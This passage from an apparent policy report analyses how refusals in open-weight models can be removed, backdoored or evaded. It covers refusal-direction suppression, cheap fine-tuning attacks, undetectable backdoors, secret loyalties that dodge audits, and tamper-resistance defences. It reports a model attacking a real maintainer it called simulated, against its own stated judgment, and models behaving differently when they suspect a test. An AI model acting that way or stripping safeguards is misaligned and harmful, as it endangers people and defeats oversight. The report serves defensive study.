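In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run they observed with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

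Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This is strong evidence against testing an agent by interviewing it. A benefits agent might correctly explain that disclosing a file is illegal and then disclose it during a long task.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it noticed more often that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

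A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use. If it does harm in a test because it thinks the people affected aren't real, it may be safer in real use, but only if it can tell when people are real, which Mythos 5 could not do reliably. Someone trying to coerce the benefits agent could try to exploit this by telling it that its records are dummy data.

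Small open models recognise tests less well. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 of them, with up to 32 billion weights each, to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Some of this success came from recognising the usual format of tests. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622.

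They also measured whether such cues changed behaviour. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, so a tester who announces the test may overestimate how often a model refuses. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so the prospect of being graded was not the only thing that made these models refuse more. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, in one case by 30 percentage points.

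One remedy is to make the test more like real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. A city with its own copy of an open model could go further and replay its past cases without sending anyone's records to a supplier. Even then, a clean result would leave some doubt. AISI found that newer models refused less often to help with safety research, but it warns that its tests covered only a limited number of scenarios and that it cannot rule out that recognizing a test affected how the models behaved.

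A model's internal activity may also contain the information that it is being tested when its behaviour shows no sign of this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, detected this information in all six open models they studied. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined 11 open models and consistently found a stronger signal inside the model than in its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can look for that signal, which is not possible through the company's service alone.

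## What the inside of the model shows about its refusals

A model may still release the records in response to a request nobody tried, no matter how many trials it has passed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this point as part of a broader argument. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and may well miss a failure that needs an unusual input. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

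With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights, watch the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model. The auditor can calculate which changes to a message would most weaken a refusal instead of guessing at wordings, and can look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than many even-handed answers.

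Open weights give this access to everyone, including the gang. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model. A developer can publish the weights but still keep private what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information, such as the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

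Black-box tests still have the advantage of recording how the system behaves, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should therefore be the minimum for any audit. An internal pattern that looks like a refusal is useful to the city only if it predicts what the agent will do with the records.

### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusal corresponds to anything simple in that space. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion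 weights.

For each model, they recorded the internal activity on a set of harmful requests and on a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number, and the second doesn't help predict refusal. A new request that produces (4.8, 2) lies far along the direction, so the model will probably refuse it.

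Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusals or only accompanies them. They added it to the models' activity on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests.

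The models kept nearly all their other abilities. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge with the direction suppressed and 79.9% without suppression. Scores on school mathematics and science questions also barely moved in most models. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, by 2.3 points for the same Llama model. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

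This is mildly reassuring for someone who suspects that a refusal is only for show. The models had an internal mechanism that responded to harmful requests they had not seen before, so they had not just memorised a list of forbidden questions. Changing that mechanism also changed what they did. However, a model that refuses only when it recognises a test could have the same mechanism. An auditor with the weights can look for this by comparing how strongly the mechanism responds to requests that look real and to requests that look like tests.

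The finding is bad news for anyone who worries about who controls the model, because the refusal mechanism is small and largely separate from the model's competence. A benefits agent that lost it could still read income statements and write to applicants, which is what the director would want from a replacement. Removing the mechanism also takes few resources, as the next section explains.

Arditi and colleagues did not know what the direction represents, and thought it might be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They also warned that larger or later models might differ.

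### More than one direction

Later researchers found that the single direction was a simplification. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions also controls refusal, as long as none of them has a negative weight. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

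Two directions at right angles may still affect each other, because a change in an early layer spreads through later ones. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if suppressing one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In one small model, suppressing more of these directions together had a larger effect, which suggests that they are different parts of the mechanism.

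Models also decline for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found separate directions for "I don't know" and "that would be unsafe", and each pushed the model towards the matching explanation.

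This variety protects the city less than it might seem to. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, the models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, but their refusals of safety-related requests collapsed. The safety-related requests included requests for help with crimes, and an illegal order to disclose records would probably belong in the same group.

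The thinness may come from how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced it in one small model, OLMo 2 1B, to training examples whose refusals nearly all began the same way. More varied openings spread the mechanism out and made it harder to suppress. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained to give longer, explained refusals still refused more than 90% of the time after similar suppression, and that the suppression did more damage to their general abilities. These results suggest that a developer can tie refusal more closely to a model's general abilities, though an attacker can try other methods.

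Removing refusals may change other behavior even in ordinary models. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original models with stripped copies on decisions that involved nothing to refuse. The originals had not refused once in 10,800 decisions. The stripped copies from both model families were more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but one family became more confident and the other less. If a director installed a stripped copy, it might therefore also decide routine benefit claims a little differently.

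### Would legal reasoning be harder to separate?

Most of the harmful requests in these experiments are obviously harmful, such as a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. But the director's request for a list of recipients who campaigned against the mayor looks much like a lawful request for a list of recipients whose payments are late. To refuse it, the agent has to work out what the list is for, recall who is allowed to see such records, conclude that the disclosure would be illegal, and act on that conclusion.

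The legal knowledge would probably be hard to remove without making the agent worse at its lawful work, which depends on the confidentiality rules every day. But a coercer only needs to break the link between concluding that an act is illegal and declining to do it, which can be done with the knowledge left intact.

There is good evidence that the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it can break. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for the two inside a model. A model whose refusal had been suppressed could still internally represent the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) also finds recognition and refusal separable and proposes training that couples them.

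*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) comes closest to testing the question. It measured how accurately three models made moral judgments before and after their refusal direction was suppressed. OLMo went from 75% to 79% and Qwen from 87.5% to 81%, but suppressing random directions changed their scores at least as much. Llama fell from 75% to 60%, while suppressing random directions left it at about 75%. Llama's refusals seem to draw on a broad sense of right and wrong, so suppressing them damaged its judgment as well. The test had only 48 items, but it suggests that whether refusal can be removed without harming moral judgment depends on how the model was trained. A law-following agent built more like Llama would lose some of its legal judgment along with its refusals. That would inconvenience a director who needs the agent to keep doing its job, but it wouldn't stop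 someone who only wants one file.

Models that nobody has tampered with can also act against their own judgment, as Mythos 5 did in the replays. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models whose choices under pressure departed from their own moral judgment. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to that judgment than an equally long task with no moral content did. In OLMo 3, just naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the improvement.

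If the agent has to write out its legal reasoning before it acts, that reasoning might become part of the refusal mechanism and make it harder to remove. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that suppressing a single direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models it tested, but that refusal was harder to separate cleanly from their general abilities than in ordinary chat models.

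*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's written reasoning contributes to its refusals. The researchers tested one model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Shifting the model's internal activity away from refusal reversed 39% of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept and 70% when it was removed, so the reasoning helped to maintain the refusals. But when the model wrote new reasoning during the shift, 94% of the refusals were reversed, because the shift had changed the reasoning too. A benefits agent altered in the same way might write a plausible legal argument for handing over the records.

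The visible reasoning may also have little effect on whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) used the internal activity of four open reasoning models, before any visible reasoning, to predict whether they would refuse. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the predictor rated the refused request as the likelier refusal 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. About 74% of the passages in which the model appeared to weigh both sides came after the outcome was settled. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes another weakness in partly trained reasoning models, where the internal signal for refusal drops sharply at the very end of the reasoning.

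Ri and colleagues point out that deciding early is not a fault when the request is plainly harmful. A hard legal question might need more real deliberation, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments used agents trained to reason about the law. On present evidence, legal reasoning would probably make a refusal somewhat harder to remove without damaging the model's competence, but the step from judging a request to acting on that judgment would remain the refusal's weak point.

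### Backdoors that inspection can miss

Everything so far concerns a refusal mechanism that nobody has tried to hide. A dishonest developer could add a backdoor that switches the refusal off, and hide it from people who inspect the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a backdoor can be made undetectable in some cases. One of its results covers any machine-learning model whose auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. An input triggers the backdoor if it contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key has almost no chance of producing one by accident in any realistic number of trials.

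Publishing the weights does not fully answer this, because inspection may not find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain learning methods, a backdoor can stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that "undetectable" here means that no efficient procedure can tell the altered model from a clean one. The proof assumes, as proofs in cryptography usually do, that a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice.

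That second proof does not cover the kind of model behind a benefits agent. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, while language models have dozens. It also requires weights that start out random in a known way, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes is not true of models that have already been trained. Other researchers have extended the result to language models, but only with a cryptographic tool that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) narrows the gap by extending white-box undetectability to networks with many layers, in a stronger form that holds regardless of the auditor's computing power.

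None of this shows that any published model has such a backdoor, but it does mean that a clean inspection cannot prove there is none. How much that matters depends on who is trying to coerce the agent. A gang faces the same refusal as before unless it can steal or buy the key. The developer, or a government that can give the developer orders, might already have it.

### Secret loyalties and the record of audits

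A hidden fault need not have a fixed trigger. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or organisation and otherwise behaves normally. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2025 that models secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help a small group stage a coup. In the benefits office, an agent might refuse all illegal requests except those that help the mayor.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of this kind in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* to test ways of finding them. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users who already held extreme views to take violent or otherwise harmful action that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

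The auditors used only black-box methods, such as questioning the model or writing the start of its answer for it. Their five standard techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician it served. The techniques also failed when the auditors knew only what kind of conversation would trigger it. Even when the auditors knew the politician, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model.

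Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had another model rate random samples for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the top rating came from the harmful set. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three top-rated samples did, which is still enough to start an investigation. An outsider who has only the published weights can't check the training data this way.

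Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, though they cite earlier work in which simple measurements of internal activity detected backdoored models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared black-box and white-box methods on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

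With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

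Part of the trouble was interpreting what the tools found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool detected internal activity related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have followed up on this finding.

Earlier exercises with human auditors also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

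The most encouraging result comes from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which reports a method that requires fine-tuning the suspect model and so needs the weights. It worked on all seven of the *AuditBench* models it was tried on. Those seven were selected from 13 because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour when given a suitable prompt, so a loyalty that rarely shows itself could be harder to find.

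An auditor of the benefits agent would at least have some suspects, perhaps the mayor, the director, the developer and the security service. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each suspect against each situation that might trigger the loyalty, and comparing the results with those for people nobody suspects. With 10 suspects, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 10,000 conversations, plus those needed for the comparisons. A newspaper or a claimants' association could run that many on its own copy of an open model, but it would miss the loyalty if the beneficiary or the trigger was not on its lists.

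## How cheaply refusals can be removed, and attempts to make removal costly

Removing a refusal takes little work because the benefits agent already has every skill it would need to hand over the records. Someone who wants a copy without the refusal only needs to change when the agent uses those skills.

Removing a model's refusals is a much smaller job than teaching it a new skill. A model needs a great deal of French text to learn to write French, but once it can, a few examples are enough to get it to answer in French. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads an open model gets its skills for free and pays only to remove the refusals.

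Developers train models to do what users ask, and then to decline certain requests, so refusal is an exception to a much broader tendency to comply. Training a model on a few examples of granting such requests can push it back towards that tendency, which is probably why it then also grants requests unlike any of the examples.

### What removal has cost since 2023

In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples. This cost less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, but the attack also worked on Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

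The same year, Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of the largest chat version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The Combating Terrorism Center puts the refusal rate after such an attack at roughly 1%.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A city that fine-tunes its agent on old forms and letters could therefore weaken the agent's refusals by accident, so it should repeat its refusal tests after every fine-tuning run.

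Removal has since become easier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by AISI that safeguards could be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU, describes free software that automates the removal and can finish in a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that this used to be work for a senior data scientist, but that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough.

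*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so mainly well-resourced groups can alter them. Still, the Combating Terrorism Center reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release, and that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The Center wrote at the time that nobody outside the company could say how well K3's safeguards would survive attempts to remove them.

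Most people who want a model stripped of its refusals can download one that somebody else has made. In May 2026 WYSU reported that Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. In September NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number lower, at more than 5,000, and said there had been none in 2023. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories (public folders of model files) containing models that people had altered to weaken their safeguards.

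These counts probably overstate how many different models are available, since several repositories can hold versions of the same model. They better indicate how easily someone can find a copy with its refusals removed.

Models modified to remove refusals usually comply with requests that the originals would refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and modified ones with substantially more. The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports tests of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

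Models keep most of their competence when their refusals are removed. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), removing refusals from one model lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that the damage can be greater in the largest models, where the outcome is harder to predict.

A developer cannot repair a model's refusals once its weights are published. If it finds a better way to train refusals, it can publish a new version, but the old one stays in circulation and users may prefer it. Hosting sites can take down copies whose refusals have been removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Attackers also keep finding cheaper methods, so the cost of removing a published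 model's refusals tends to fall.

### How to measure resistance to tampering

Tamper resistance measures how many training updates a model's safeguards can withstand, much as makers rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a stated set of tools. An update is one round of training, which adjusts the model's weights slightly.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a precise definition. For an attack A, let τ(A) be the number of updates before the safeguard fails. The model's resistance to a family of attacks is the smallest such number:

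tamper resistance = minimum of τ(A) over all attacks A in the family

If a safeguard lasts 5,000 updates against one attack and 40 against another, it effectively lasts only 40, because the attacker can choose the second attack. A developer who tests only the first can truthfully report 5,000, so the figure means little unless the developer also states which attacks it covers.

What counts as failure also depends on how the model is used. A person with a private copy can repeat a request a hundred times and keep the best answer, so a refusal that holds nine times in ten does not stop them. A director who wants an agent that obeys her every day needs a much higher compliance rate.

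The number of updates an attack needs also doesn't determine how much money it costs. One update costs far more on a model with a trillion weights than on one with eight billion, and attackers may spend money before the first update, for example to find out which attack works. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates and say that anyone who wants a guarantee about cost must add the cost of preparation separately.

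By this measure, current defences are weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of updates. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences last only several hundred updates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure for unlearning (training a finished model to lose a particular ability). *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

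### Training that anticipates tampering

One kind of defence rehearses the attack during training. The best-known example is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it works. At each step the training program simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run and measures how the altered model responds to harmful requests. It then adjusts the original weights so that the model would be more likely to refuse even after such an attack. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

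harmfulness after the simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability

λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives to ordinary ability. If λ is too low, the model may keep its refusals under attack but perform ordinary tasks badly.

SEAM, a method by Wang and colleagues, is meant to shape a model's weights so that fine-tuning that improves it at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else. If this worked on a law-following agent, it would hinder the director, who needs her replacement to go on deciding claims, more than it would hinder someone who wants one illegal task done and doesn't care what else breaks.

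Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks of a kind TAR and SEAM don't target raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR generally resisted these attacks better than SEAM. Both defences also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions. When the researchers added one of the new attacks to the training, success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

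That improvement may not last, because the developer has to choose its defence before publishing the model and cannot revise it in the copies people have downloaded. An attacker can then study the model for as long as they like and pick a method the developer did not train against. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that existing defences train against only a narrow class of attacks.

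### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other main defence is to filter dangerous material, such as the literature on biological weapons, out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing skill as well as remove its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful examples from training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Tse and colleagues also call filtering one of the most durable defences available.

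It is less clear whether filtering training data makes a model less useful. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering may harm useful abilities. Both could be right, since a model trained on nothing about dangerous pathogens may write business letters as well as an unfiltered model but be less useful to a vaccine researcher.

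Filtering is also hard to do completely. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers struggle to ensure they have caught everything because training sets are so large. Even if they do, a model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it later, in a document or through a search tool.

### The same model, written differently

In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues cast doubt on how much of the measured advantage comes from the missing knowledge. They took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote some of the weights without changing the models' behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about hazardous biology and measured how quickly each learned.

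Two models can behave identically but learn at different speeds. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input by 6 whether the weights are a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6. In the simplest form of training, a small update changes the model's output by an amount roughly proportional to a² + b², which is 13 for the first version and 37 for the second. The second version therefore learns almost three times as fast from the same example.

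The table gives averages over three runs of 293 updates each, except for the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Correct on the questions used in training | Correct on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
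| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After its weights were rewritten, it caught up on the training questions. On new questions, it closed more than half of the gap but stayed six points behind. With only three runs, that difference could be due to chance.

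The last row is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on such measurements. Rosati and colleagues made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one without removing anything from its training data. A developer could do the same and publish an impressive figure, but an attacker could then undo the resistance by rewriting the weights again. Rewriting them takes little compute, because it needs only a single pass over some of the weights and no further training.

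Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is accounted for. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three short runs on one pair of models. They used a simple training rule and say that other rules need their own analysis. They also compared filtered models only with unfiltered ones, so they did not test whether filtering works better than the defences that developers add later. Those defences may have the same weakness. In a single comparison on a small model that had unlearned a task, recovering the task took 25 updates with rewriting and 280 without it.

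More generally, they prove mathematically that a model can contain no information about a forbidden task when its developer releases it and still learn that task quickly. In one example they construct, the model needs only a single update. This is possible because ordinary training can leave a model with everything it needs except the last step. A model trained on plenty of harmless microbiology may need little more training to learn the part that the developer left out.

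Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attacker down, but they object to treating a model's lack of knowledge as a guarantee. To offer a guarantee, a developer has to show that learning stays slow even when the attacker rewrites the weights first.

### Why filtering does not fit law-following

Even perfect filtering would help little with the benefits agent, because filtering suits knowledge that is dangerous, fairly self-contained and irrelevant to the model's job. An office that pays housing benefit loses nothing, for example, if its agent never learned how to culture pathogens.

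Knowledge of how to break the law is different, because an agent needs it to keep the law. A law against disclosing medical information without consent has to describe the disclosure it forbids. Court judgments describe frauds in detail. An agent that checks applications for altered payslips has to know what people alter, and could use that knowledge to alter one. If the developer removed all this material, the agent would be worse at its job and would break the law more often, because it would fail to recognise illegal requests.

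The Combating Terrorism Center similarly argues that a system that reasons like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives, and that the same competence makes it worth building. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which is valuable to honest customers and also useful for attacking computers.

Two known limits of filtering make it even less suited to this case. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that filtering prevents complex harms, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text, and copying a list of names into a message is very simple. Filtering also cannot stop a model from misusing information it receives after training, and the city gives the agent access to its records, including every recipient's address.

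Filtering training data could still make a model less useful to people who have removed its refusals. The developer of a model meant only for office work could leave out material on writing malicious software, and a gang that wanted to break into the city's systems would then get less help from it. But most developers sell general-purpose models, and their customers want models that can program.

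The developer of a law-following agent therefore has to protect the agent's disposition to refuse. The Combating Terrorism Center wants refusal built into a model so deeply that removing it would destroy the abilities that make the model worth taking. It calls this one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety and says that no developer of open models has publicly and convincingly demonstrated a solution.

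### What a higher cost would buy

People who work on tamper resistance can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, because fewer people would remove it if that took a month of expert work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.

The earlier condition for going around the refusal gives a way to test this reply. Using a stripped copy pays if sG > S, where G is the value of the prize, s is the chance that the copy gets it, and S is the total cost. That cost has two parts, the cost R of obtaining a stripped copy and the cost P of getting it into position:

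S = R + P

Tamper resistance raises R. Whether that deters anyone depends on how large R is beside sG and P.

The gang that wants letters imitating the benefits office can use the copy on its own computers, so P is zero. If the letters would bring in $30,000 and s is close to one, paying $200 to remove the model's refusals is an easy decision. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise R to $2,000, and the gang would still go ahead. Only a 150-fold increase would stop it. But the tenfold increase would stop a lone fraudster who expected to make $1,000.

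That assumes everyone has to strip the model themselves, but one group can do it and publish the result, as Tse and colleagues point out, and R then falls almost to zero for everyone else. The defence therefore has to deter the person in the world with the strongest motive. If 500 fraudsters would each pay $100 for a stripped copy, whoever makes the first one can earn $50,000.

Some people would remove refusals without being paid. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also said he was working to keep the tool available in case hosting sites take down models whose refusals have been removed. Someone with those motives may see a strong defence as a reason to try harder.

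The cheapest other model that can do the job also sets a ceiling on R. If a developer released a model that nobody could strip, the gang would use one of the thousands of stripped copies already online, because writing a convincing letter does not take the newest model. A better defence therefore protects only against uses that need abilities the older models lack, and only until someone publishes a comparable model without that defence. Even that delay could be valuable for the most dangerous scientific skills, though it is much less useful against fraud.

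For a gang that wants the records themselves, P is far larger than R. If R falls from $200 to zero, the expected loss in the earlier example falls from $40,000 to $39,800, so cheap removal makes almost no difference to the gang.

For the director, P is low. She could replace the agent for $10,000, with a 90% chance of getting something worth $1,000,000 to her. To deter her, tamper resistance would have to add $890,000 to her costs, more than 4,000 times what it cost to remove refusals from the largest Llama 2 model. She also faces the same ceiling on R as everyone else, since she could install a different model that never refused.

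Damage to the model's competence would not easily deter her either. If removing the agent's refusals also halved her chance of success to 45%, she would still expect to gain $440,000. The replacement would stop being worth $10,000 only if her chance fell below 1%.

A check on which model the city is running could achieve that without making the model harder to strip of its refusals. If an independent auditor noticed the replacement and stopped it before she got the list 99 times in 100, her chance of success would fall from 90% to 0.9%. The attempt would then be worth $9,000 to her and would cost $10,000, even if the stripped copy were free.

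## Checking that the deployed agent is the model that was inspected

Tests of the published model are evidence about the city's agent only if the city is running the same file. Staff may have weakened the refusals by accident, or the director may have installed a copy with the refusals removed. Either change can go unnoticed unless outsiders can check the deployed copy.

### Fingerprints and signatures

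A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard program calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Anyone who downloads an open model can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one the city reports. They can check the file without trusting anyone, but they still have to trust the city about what it is running, because it could report the right fingerprint and run another model.

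Harmless changes alter the fingerprint too. If the city fine-tunes the model on its own forms, or compresses it to run on cheaper machines, outsiders can no longer match it to the original. The city would have to publish its own version for them to test. It may not want to do that if it trained the model on real letters, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

The developer adds a digital signature to the fingerprint using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so nobody can pass off a stripped copy as the original. This works only if the developer keeps the secret key safe and signs only versions it stands behind. A thief with the key could sign anything, and so could a developer acting under government orders. The signature on an old version with weak refusals also remains valid.

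### Attestation by the hardware

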